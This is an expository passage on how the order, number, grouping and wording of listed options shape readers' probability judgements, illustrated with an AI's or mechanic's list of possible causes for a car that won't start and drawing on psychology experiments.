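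Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022), in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, suspected that people were responding to the way the question introduced the two sequences. Speakers tend to use something common as the point of comparison, so people may have assumed that the sequence whose figure was given was more common. To test this, Leong and colleagues gave some of their 388 students a reversed question, which said that 72 families had the less typical sequence. With the reversed question, 57% judged the less typical sequence to be more common and 17% judged it less common. With the original question, 72% judged it less common.

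A second experiment removed typicality as a factor. Students read that 72 marbles in an assortment were red and estimated how many were blue, or the reverse. In each version, about 70% gave a number below 72. A tendency to guess below any stated number could also explain this result, but the birth-sequence effect appeared even when the stated figure was only 12, which leaves less room to guess low.

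In the third experiment, students acted as the speakers. They learned which of two birth sequences was more common and chose which to mention first in a report to a friend. When the typical sequence was more common, 92% put it first, and when the other was more common, 86% put that one first. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the sequence mentioned first is more common. A reader who knew these habits and had no other reason to favour either sequence should be about 87% to 92% sure of this, but would not know how much more common it is.

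This is an inference from a speaker's choice of words, although the students gave their own estimates and nobody asked them what the speaker believed. The inference also depends on one item serving as the reference point for the other. In "the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump", no part is a reference point for the others.

The reference point can also come second. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", in which boys set the standard. Their 597 American participants read a report that described girls and boys as equal, in one word order or the other, and then said who was naturally more skilled at maths. In a separate test, they matched fictional journalists' beliefs with the sentences those journalists would write. Their choices agreed with the theory's predictions 76% of the time,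 compared with 50% for guessing.

Some participants drew the inference but did not adopt the belief. Holmes and colleagues asked them which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who did not mention the sentences comparing girls and boys, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among those who mentioned them, 51% and 29% did. Both groups did about equally well on the journalist test, so those who mentioned the sentences had probably noticed the hint and resisted it, though Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is indirect. The two groups responded similarly when the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom people had no strong stereotype.

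A car owner who fitted a new battery last week may conclude from the list that the model considers the battery the most likely cause, and still think the model is wrong. An experiment on option lists would therefore need to ask people both what they think the AI believes and what they believe themselves.

It can be hard to tell whether people are reasoning about a speaker at all. In *Pragmatic Inference of Intended Referents from Binomial Word Order*, Ivanova and Levy (2018) showed 106 people a phrase of the form "A and B", then three pairs of pictures, and asked which pair matched the phrase best. People strongly preferred pairs with A on the left and, to a lesser extent, pairs in which A was larger than B. Ivanova and Levy then compared two versions of the rational speech act model. In the first, listeners considered how a speaker would have ordered the words. In the second, they just preferred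 pictures that matched the word order. The first version accounted for 91% of the variation in people's choices, and the second for 90%.

### Being drawn to the first option

Order can also affect choices when there is no speaker to reason about. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) approached 207 people at a Boston train station and offered them one of two similar pieces of bubble gum. The experimenter put the pieces on a clipboard one after the other, in random order. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it.

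Favoring the first of two pieces of gum is a bias in choice, because the order in which someone puts them down implies nothing about their quality. Carney and Banaji found a similar pattern with salespeople, teams and convicted criminals. The first option had an advantage in a test of how quickly people associated each option with good or bad words, but people's stated preferences showed no significant difference. An owner who has time to think about which part to test may therefore be little influenced by the order.

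Toddlers often favour the last option. UC Irvine's *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019) describes research in which they chose the last option 85.2% of the time when they answered aloud, but only 51.6% of the time when they pointed to a sticker of what they wanted. The researchers attribute this to working memory, since a child who can't see the options may remember only the most recent one. The toddlers' answers shouldn't be read as judgements about whether the questioner preferred cake or broccoli.

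No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people who hear "A or B" consider A more likely. The closest may be *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which tested how 326 people completed texts containing several "or" phrases. The order of the options changed the results by a few percentage points, not always in the same direction, and the task didn't involve judging probabilities. The claim that readers take the first option in a list as the most likely therefore rests on analogy.

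### Other reasons for an order

Even a reader who looks for meaning in the order can explain it in several ways. The simplest is alphabetical order. A list of "brakes, clutch or gearbox" could be alphabetical or run from most to least likely. The reply about the car can't be alphabetical, because the fuel pump would come before the starter motor.

Habit fixes the order of many common pairs. Goldberg and Lee cite a study by Sandra Mollin of more than 200 frequent English pairs over two centuries, in which 93% had a preferred order and about 1% had reversed it. Someone who says a missed call was from "Mum or Dad" may well think Dad is more likely and just be using the familiar phrase. Sound also affects the order, since people tend to put shorter names before longer ones.

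Speakers also tend to mention what is already under discussion before anything new. Clarke and colleagues use this principle to explain why people start with a landmark that everyone can see. If the owner writes, "My car won't start, and I only replaced the battery in spring," a reply may begin with the battery because the owner brought it up.

A doctor may list the most dangerous possibility first. According to *The logic of medical reasoning*, doctors order possible diagnoses by likelihood but must also consider how urgent each one is. Chest pain that spreads to the shoulders could mean a heart attack, acute pancreatitis or a blood clot in the lung, and a doctor who suspects a heart attack needs to test for it promptly. A patient who assumes the first diagnosis is the most likely could be badly frightened.

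For a mechanic, the best order may depend on how long each check takes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a cable is loose, which takes two minutes to check, and a 50% chance that the starter motor has failed, which takes an hour. Checking the cable first, and the starter motor only if the cable is fine, takes 50 minutes on average (2 + 0.8 × 60). The opposite order takes 61 minutes (60 + 0.5 × 2). A helpful mechanic would therefore name the cable first, even though the starter motor is more likely to be at fault.

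Some speakers put the most likely option last, where it has the most effect, as in "It could be the starter motor or the fuel pump, or you could just be out of petrol." Tone of voice usually makes this clear in speech, but in a typed reply the word "just" may be the only clue.

### How much order could convey

We can calculate how much a reader could learn from the order if none of these complications applied. The calculation assumes that the named options are the only possibilities, that the speaker lists them from most to least likely, and that before reading the list, the reader considers every way of dividing the probability among them equally plausible. With two options, the probability of the first is then equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, so it averages 75%, which leaves 25% for the second.

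With n options, the average probability of the one in position k is

(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

The case of three options shows where this comes from. If someone divides a whole at random into three shares, the smallest is 1/9 on average. Subtracting that from each share leaves 2/3 of the whole, divided at random between the two larger shares. As with two options, the larger gets three-quarters of what remains, or 1/2, and the smaller gets a quarter, or 1/6. Adding 1/9 back to all three shares gives averages of 61.1%, 27.8% and 11.1%.

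| Number of options | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Each, if the order means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | | | | 50% |
| 3 | 61% | 28% | 11% | | | 33% |
| 4 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% | | 25% |
| 5 | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% | 20% |

So order could convey a lot. With three options, knowing the order nearly doubles the probability of the first and cuts that of the last to a third. But these are averages over very different distributions. The order guarantees only that the first of three options has at least a one-in-three chance, the second at most one in two, and the third at most one in three. Both the lopsided model (92%, 5%, 3%) and the balanced one (36%, 34%, 30%) fit within those limits.

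Total variation distance is a convenient measure of how far the reader's probabilities are from the model's. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each option, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ × Σ |reader's probability − model's probability|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. It is also the share of probability the reader would have to move between options to match the model. When an owner takes the order at face value and the model is lopsided, their probabilities differ by about 31, 23 and 8 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 31 points, so the distance is 0.31. For the balanced model, it is 0.25.

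The faithfulness formula uses the same differences but averages them over the number of assertions. Adding a fourth cause to which both the reader and the model assign almost no probability would therefore raise the faithfulness score but hardly change the total variation distance.

An owner who thinks there is a 50% chance that the list runs from most to least likely, and a 50% chance that the order means nothing, should average the two sets of figures, which gives 47%, 31% and 22%. The table compares this reader with three others, including the one from the faithfulness example who assumed a steep drop.

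| How the owner reads the order | Decoded distribution | Distance from lopsided model | Distance from balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It means nothing | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| It may be a ranking | 47%, 31%, 22% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| It is a ranking | 61%, 28%, 11% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| It is a ranking with a clear favourite | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Correctly reading the order as a ranking brings an owner closer to the lopsided model but further from the balanced one. As with the faithfulness scores, no single reading comes close to both. An owner who expects AI systems to have a clear favourite whenever they list several options would do best with the last reading, if that expectation is right and the favourite comes first.

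## How the number and grouping of options shift people's probabilities

The way a list divides up the possibilities can shift people's probabilities even when they infer nothing about the speaker's views, such as that the options are ranked by likelihood. For example, people tend to give electrical faults in a car a higher total probability after reading "the battery, the starter motor, the wiring or a fuel fault" than after reading "an electrical fault or a fuel fault", even though both lists may cover the same possibilities.

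### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Naming the parts of an event, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to raise its support. If A can happen in only two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other, then

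s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose the owner's support is 6 for "an electrical fault" and 4 for "a fuel fault", so the owner puts the probability of an electrical fault at 60%. If naming the battery, the starter motor and the wiring raises their combined support to 8, that probability rises to 67%, although the owner has learned nothing new about the car.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) suggest in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that a detailed description can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make the ones they had already considered more prominent. They gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection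 and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their figures should add up to 100%.

| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (what the other figures leave) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" covers the same diseases in both columns, but naming three of them raised its total probability by 19 percentage points and roughly halved the probability given to gastroenteritis.

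The effect can be larger when people judge one outcome at a time. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. With only two outcomes, the excess disappeared. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% on average, and the other half put the chance of dying at 21%. Support theory predicts a total of 100% for two outcomes, because each group has both in mind. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports two-outcome totals both above and below 100% and proposes an extension of the theory to account for them.

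### Missing branches

The best-known experiment on incomplete lists used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start, with seven main branches, the last being "all other problems". They asked students how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned tree with three branches missing.

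| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
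| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the missing branches' share in the full tree to the 7.8% already under "all other problems". Students who saw the first pruned tree should have put nearly half of all failures in that category, but they put only 14% there. They gave most of the missing branches' probability to the branches they could see.

Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still raised the probability of "all other problems" only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors. Expertise evidently reduces the error, but few people who ask a chatbot why their car won't start have that expertise.

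Students underestimated the chance of an unnamed cause, even with a branch on the page to remind them that other causes existed. An answer like "It could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump" has no such reminder, so its readers may well assign even less probability to other causes.

### Starting from equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about cars has no reason to favour any one cause on a list, and may give them all equal probabilities. Psychologists call this an ignorance prior. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people who do know something also start from equal probabilities, and then adjust too little for what they know. Their probabilities therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

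*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of evidence and a prior belief. For a list of n options, a simple version is

judged probability = w × (probability on the evidence alone) + (1 − w) × 1/n

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the evidence. Suppose w is 0.5 and the evidence alone would lead the owner to put battery trouble at 60%, starter motor trouble at 25% and fuel trouble at 15%. The table shows how splitting one cause in two changes the owner's totals.

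| List | Battery trouble | Starter motor | Fuel trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, starter motor, fuel system | 46.7% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Flat battery, loose battery cable, starter motor, fuel system | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Battery, starter motor, fuel pump, blocked fuel filter | 42.5% | 25% | 32.5% |

Either split adds 8.3 percentage points to the owner's probability for the cause that now appears twice. Splitting the battery brings the owner's estimate closer to what the evidence supports, but splitting the fuel system makes fuel trouble seem more than twice as likely as it should. In general, splitting one of n options in two adds (1 − w) × (n − 1) / [n(n + 1)] to its total probability. For an owner who knows nothing, w is 0, and the cause goes from one of three equal shares to two of four.

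Equal shares may also explain why the long list brought the probabilities of gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy closer together in the Stanford results. Their ratio fell from about 1.6 to 1 to almost 1 to 1, but it should have stayed roughly the same if the long list had left the support for both diagnoses unchanged. Six equal shares would give 17% to each of the two diagnoses and 67% to everything else, close to the doctors' averages of 16%, 15% and 69%.

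But equal shares can't explain all the neglect in the fault trees. In the full tree, students gave vandalism 5.1%. The equal-shares part of each branch's probability, (1 − w)/7, can't have been more than that, so 1 − w was at most about 0.36. Pruning the tree cut the equal share for "all other problems" from 4/7 to 1/4, a drop of 32 percentage points. With a weight of 0.36, that would lower the 46.8% students gave these problems only to about 35%. Their estimate fell to 14%, so they must also have forgotten the missing causes or assumed that the tree had left out nothing important.

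Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested partition dependence in 2003 by rewording questions. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, while asking how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Across the three such questions in their first study, 49% of answers to the second kind of wording matched an even split over the longer set of possibilities (1/7 in the Sunday example), compared with 19% of answers to the first kind.

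In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the five original studies with 603 American adults. The table shows the participants' median answers.

| Event | Two-way wording | Many-way wording | Equal share of the longer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
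| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, though the IBM difference could easily be chance and the lacrosse result was significant on only one of two statistical tests. The weekday question is a useful check because the longer set should raise the answer there, and it did. The job question included part of a recommendation letter that called the applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking. The letter seems to have influenced answers far more than any tendency to split probability equally among the options, since even the lower median was five times the base rate.

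The effect on choices did not replicate. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people either $10 for certain or $50 if a particular share rose most that day, and 23% took the gamble under the two-way wording, compared with 11% under the other wording. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, with no real money at stake. They call their replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists it as mixed.

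Related work on choices has also had mixed results. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that people spread money and other goods across whatever groups they were given, but did so less when they had relevant experience. Ding and Feldman note that one later team failed to reproduce this with sweets in bowls, while Li and Feldman replicated the original article.

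Grouping affects probability judgements, but the effect was modest in the replication. Most of these questions also differed by only a few words between versions, but an option list sets out the categories explicitly, as in Fox and Clemen's work. A reader who knows little about the subject has little basis for adjusting their estimates.

### One strong rival or several weak ones

On the equal-shares account, splitting up the alternatives to an option should make that option look less likely. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, found that it made the option look more likely when people described their certainty in words.

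In one of their studies, 192 people read about a girl who takes a biscuit from a jar without looking. The jar held two chocolate-chip biscuits and seven others, so the chance of chocolate chip was 22%. For some readers the other seven were all oatmeal, and for the rest they were seven different kinds. Half the participants rated the chance of chocolate chip on a scale from "impossible" to "certain", scored from 0 to 10. They averaged 3.1 when the other seven were all oatmeal and 4.2 when they were all different. The other half answered in percentages, and averaged 24% and 25% respectively.

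Windschitl and Wells think that how certain people feel about an option depends mainly on how it compares with its strongest rival. Two chocolate-chip biscuits seem few beside seven oatmeal ones, but if the other seven are all different kinds, chocolate-chip is the most common, and getting one at random should feel more likely. People asked for a percentage are more likely to add up all the rivals and calculate the chance.

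Another study showed that splitting up the alternatives can make people surer of an option even when it is the favourite either way. In the study's scenario, Randy cleaned 30 of a university's 50 classrooms, and either one colleague cleaned the other 20 or four colleagues cleaned between 3 and 7 each. People felt surer that Randy had cleaned a particular room when four colleagues had shared the other 20.

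The effect also appeared when people made a real choice. Eighty students could enter one of two raffles for $20, each with 25 places. In one raffle, a person named Kirk Way held seven places. The chance of winning was 1 in 25 in both, but 65% of the students chose the raffle without him.

Adding very unlikely options to a list can even make another option seem more likely. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students how likely it was that pizza had come top in a survey of children's favourite dinners. Sometimes the only other option was hamburger, and sometimes the list also included grilled fish and aubergine parmesan, which they call duds. Over ten such questions, the average rating on an 11-point scale was 8.55 without duds and 9.37 with them. Other students, who could place imaginary bets of up to $5, bet an average of $3.77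 with duds and $3.36 without. Probability estimates given as percentages hardly changed, at 69% and 67%.

They favour contrast as the explanation, since pizza seems better liked next to aubergine parmesan. But the added options have to be very weak. In one study, students imagined holding 45 raffle tickets against one opponent with 53. Adding three opponents with 3 or 4 tickets each cut the chance of winning from 46% to 42%, but the students' average rating of how they felt about their chances rose from 4.65 to 5.79 out of 9. When the three added opponents had 20 to 28 tickets each, the chance fell to 27% and the average rating was 4.79.

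Windschitl and Chambers also tested how much careful thought reduces this error. They told 193 students to be as accurate as possible. Students who gave percentages in their own time correctly lowered their estimates by 3.8 points out of 100 when duds joined a raffle. Those who had three seconds to look at each raffle and answered on a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" raised theirs by 4.0.

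An option list could therefore affect two car owners in opposite ways. An owner who knows that starter motors and fuel pumps rarely fail may feel surer that the battery is at fault after seeing it listed with them. Someone who has never heard of either part can't tell that they are unlikely causes, and is more likely to divide the probability evenly. An experiment that asked only for percentages could miss an effect on what people do next, because people who read a chatbot's reply usually form an impression without working out a percentage.

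### Whether the categories carry information

Some of these shifts may be reasonable inferences. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues showed in 1985 that people learn from the answers a questionnaire offers. They asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". About 16% of those given the first scale reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of those given the second. Schwarz's explanation is that people take the middle of a scale to be typical, because they assume the researchers knew roughly what answers to expect.

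Craig McKenzie, a co-author of the birth-sequence experiments by Leong and colleagues, has studied the same kind of inference in speech. Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because what speakers know affects which one they choose. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. McKenzie calls this information leakage, and a listener who draws an inference from it isn't making a mistake.

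The options a reply lists could reveal what the speaker thinks is likely. If a reply to a car owner names "a flat battery, corroded battery terminals, a loose battery cable or the starter motor", three of the four options concern the battery. A speaker who thought battery trouble unlikely would probably not go into such detail about it. An owner who puts the chance of battery trouble at 75% may be giving each option the same probability, or may be reasoning sensibly about how the speaker chose which options to name.

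The same defence applies to a pruned fault tree. If the person who drew the tree knew about cars, any cause they left out is probably rare. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) call this explanation credibility and compare it with two others, availability (missing causes don't come to mind) and ambiguity (it is unclear which causes belong to which branch).

These readings can be tested with people who know that the categories carry no information, because a sensible inference should then disappear while a bias should remain. Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's own phone number. People had no reason to take their own phone number as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to well over 100%. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew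 that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, and their estimates still totaled 164%.

Redelmeier and colleagues add that if asking about an outcome made it seem more likely, the totals for two outcomes should also exceed 100%, but theirs came to 99%. This argument is weaker, because asking whether a patient will survive also brings death to mind and so gives little hint about which is more likely.

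With the raffles and the biscuit jar, people had less to infer, because they knew how many tickets or biscuits there were. In the clearest case, Windschitl and Wells showed 152 people a weather map that gave their town a 27% chance of being hit by a hurricane. One version put 70% on a single neighbouring stretch of coast, and the other divided most of the remaining risk among several shorter stretches. Average concern was 6.1 out of 9 with the single stretch and 7.0 with the shorter ones, even though both versions stated the same risk for the town. But people were equally inclined to leave in both cases.

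Inference is harder to rule out when a list comes from someone who seems well informed. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. They told one group that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and told the other the same but also named four more serious conditions. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. Naming those conditions may have made them more prominent, or the students may have assumed that someone with medical knowledge had a reason to mention them.

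An owner reading an AI's list is in much the same position as those students. Explaining how the model groups faults would help with mistaken inferences. For example, an owner who knows that the model always lists battery faults separately because repair manuals do can stop treating three battery items as a sign that the battery is to blame. But the phone-number and hurricane results suggest that an explanation wouldn't remove the whole effect, and that three battery items might still make battery trouble seem more likely than one item would.

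## Words such as "possible", and options named because they are serious

Speakers usually indicate how likely they think the options they list are. A mechanic may say that a fault "could be" the starter motor, is "possibly" the fuel pump or is "most likely" the battery, and language models use many of the same phrases. Psychologists call these phrases verbal probabilities because they express likelihood without a number. Not everyone agrees which number each phrase stands for, so the car's owner can't simply convert the mechanic's words into numbers.

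### Turning words into numbers

Most research on verbal probabilities asks people to translate them into numbers. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying that it is "possible", "certain" or "not certain" that a laptop battery will last three hours. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) summarises earlier studies of "likely" and "unlikely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares the official scales that some organisations use. The table combines figures from these papers. The standard deviation shows roughly how far a typical answer was from the average.

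| Phrase | Typical translation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 92% | Standard deviation of 15 points |
| Likely | About 70% | 60–90% on NATO's scale, 66–100% on that of the UN's climate panel |
| Possible | 53% | Standard deviation of 18 points |
| Not certain | 48% | Standard deviation of 20 points; 5% to 70% in another study |
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 10–40% on NATO's scale, 0–33% on that of the climate panel |

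Even specialists who work together can disagree widely about what such words mean. *Words of estimative probability* describes a case from 1951, when a CIA office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a probability of about 65%. When he asked members of its board, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that lay people and health professionals interpret reliably. Most people also rank "unlikely" below "possible" and "possible" below "likely".

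Treating "possible" as a fixed probability also causes problems when several options are listed. If the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump are each "possible", and "possible" means 53%, the probabilities add up to 159%. An owner who scales them down to total 100% gives each a third, as would someone who knew nothing about cars. Teigen points out that the official scales seem to assume that every question has just two answers. NATO's scale, for example, equates an "even chance" with 40–60%, but if a hundred people hold one raffle ticket each, they all have an even chance of winning, which is 1%.

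### What people call possible

In another method, called the "which outcome" method, researchers show people how often each outcome occurs and ask which one they would call possible, rather than asking how likely a "possible" outcome is.

In their first experiment, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon showed 50 people a chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted. The times ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and the middle value was the most common. Participants completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours", and similar sentences about weight lost on a diet and jeans shrinking in the wash. In each case, 73% to 77% chose the largest value, although only about 5% of the batteries had lasted that long. When asked what was certain, 76% to 80% chose the smallest value, which was just as rare.

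Participants could also add a few words to the number. Most who did wrote "up to" after "possible" and "at least" after "certain". They were apparently describing the limits of a range, which makes sense for batteries, because a battery that lasts 3.5 hours has also lasted 1.5. But a faulty fuel pump doesn't include a flat battery in the same way, so the result may not apply to a list of causes.

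Juanchich and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with separate categories. In one scenario, Jason has won a car from a collection in which 65% are black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. The 98 students completed a sentence about the car's colour that began with "It is possible", "It is entirely possible" or "It is not completely certain". They did the same for three other scenarios, including one about how a man's wife would travel to work. The table shows which categories they named across all four.

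| Phrase | Most frequent | Least frequent | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Entirely possible | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Not certain | 55% | 37% | 9% |

For the cars alone, 84%, 65% and 50% of people named black after the three phrases. People hardly ever named a category with a middling share of 20% to 30%, although those shares are about as close to the percentage people usually take "possible" to mean as the favourites' shares of 60% to 70%.

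Translating "possible" as the usual 53% can therefore be about right on average even when it is wrong in nearly every case. The colours people called possible made up 56% of the collection on average, but 31 of the 32 people who completed that sentence named either black, which made up 65% of the collection, or white, which made up 5%. A listener who assumed 53% would be 12 points too low for black and 48 points too high for white.

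"Entirely possible" leaves more doubt about whether the speaker means a high or low probability. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people may use it for something rare that others shouldn't overlook. A mechanic who says "It's entirely possible that it's the fuel pump" could think the pump is the most likely cause, or could have seen a few such cases and want the owner to bear them in mind.

Half the students saw the categories from rarest to most common and the other half saw them in reverse, which made no difference to their choices. Because the students were acting as speakers, this doesn't show what readers infer from the order of a list. The students could name only one category per sentence. A speaker who lists three options out of four has to include at least one middling option, so finding one on a list is less surprising than the table suggests.

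People answered more literally when the sentence contained a number. In the last experiment, they completed sentences such as "There is around a 50% chance that a battery will last ... hours". After "around 50%", 92% of their answers were the common values between the two extremes. After "around 10%", 82% were one of the extremes, whose true shares were 5% or 10%. Evidently, people can match a numerical probability to a chart, even though they complete a sentence about a "possible" battery life with a rare maximum.

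The preference for extremes also depends on giving people the word "possible". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, let 114 British adults fill in both the phrase and the value. Only 15% of the usable sentences named an extreme value. The most common phrase was "likely", while "possible" appeared in about 4% of the sentences. When another group picked phrases from a list, four of the nine people who chose "possible", "unlikely" or "certain" for the battery named an extreme value, compared with 1% of the rest. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a speaker who chooses "possible" over "likely" may have something unusual in mind.

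### "Likely" among many options

In six studies with 2,228 people, Teigen and colleagues found that people call an outcome "likely" if it is typical, even when its probability is low. In one study, participants saw a graph of what a new road might cost. Costs between 100 and 110 million, in the middle of the graph, had a 15% chance, and 88% of participants called them likely. Costs above 130 million had an 18% chance, but only 28% called those likely.

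Another study used options with no natural middle. An exam question would come from a bank of 100 questions about eight countries, including 25 about the UK and 20 about Russia. Although a question about the UK had a 25% chance, 89% of people called it likely, and 79% said the same of Russia. Canada, France, Germany and Italy also had 25 questions combined, but only 40% of people said a question about one of those four was likely. Most participants could read the chart correctly, and those who answered every comprehension question correctly used "likely" much as the rest did.

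Among several options, "likely" may mean little more than "more probable than most of the others". The more options there are, the further this can be from the probability people usually take "likely" to mean. Suppose a fault has ten plausible causes and the battery is the most probable, at 20%. A mechanic could naturally say that it's likely to be the battery. An owner who takes this to mean 70% would leave only 30% for the other nine causes, which together have an 80% chance.

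People make this mistake even about their own predictions. In the first of the 2023 experiments, participants gave an average probability of 64% to the outcomes they had chosen, about twice what the charts showed. In a later experiment with 225 people, those who had chosen only the most common range of values estimated quite accurately how many of the tested batteries fell within it, but greatly overestimated the probability that a battery would do so. Researchers studying what readers infer from a list of options could therefore get different answers depending on whether they ask "How likely is it?" or "Out of 100 cars like this, how many?"

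Adding "most" to "likely" doesn't seem to help much. Teigen and colleagues asked one group what range of costs experts would describe as "likely", and another group what range they would describe as "most likely". The answers were almost the same, about 87 to 132 million and 91 to 136 million. Taken literally, "most likely the battery" means only that no other cause has a higher probability, so the battery's probability could be as low as a third if there are three possible causes, or a tenth if there are ten.

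This weakens the inference the owner drew from the missing "most likely the battery" in the naming-rule example. If speakers also use "most likely" for a favourite with a 36% probability, its absence is no longer evidence for the balanced model.

A stronger word doesn't always convey more confidence, either. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024), participants imagined two men in a pub. One said that a town was 50 miles away, and the other said he was certain that another town was 50 miles away. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% chose the man who had not mentioned certainty. One explanation is that people don't usually vouch for a fact unless someone might dispute it. "It's the battery" may therefore sound surer than "I'm certain it's the battery".

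### Towards an outcome or away from it

People translate "possible" and "not certain" into almost the same numbers, but "possible" draws attention to why something might happen, and "not certain" to why it might not. Teigen calls this directionality. A simple test is to add "because" and see how people finish the sentence. After "It is possible that the tennis player will win", they mention her strengths, and after "It is uncertain", they mention her opponent's.

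This difference affects the advice people give. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants read about a woman considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, compared with a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". People translate both phrases as a probability of roughly 30% to 35%. Among participants who received a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

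Directional phrases can also indicate what the speaker thought before. Teigen describes research in which speakers tended to call an outcome "probable" if its probability had risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it had fallen from 90% to 60%. An owner who hears "It isn't certain that it's the battery" can reasonably suspect that someone had been fairly sure it was.

A list introduced by "It could be" puts every option in positive terms. The mechanic could just as truthfully have said that it isn't certain to be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump. The "could be" wording gives the owner three things to check, while the "isn't certain" wording sounds like advice to wait before buying anything. If readers respond like the people advising Marianne, the choice of wording could change what the owner does even if the owner infers the same probabilities from both.

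### Bad news and tact

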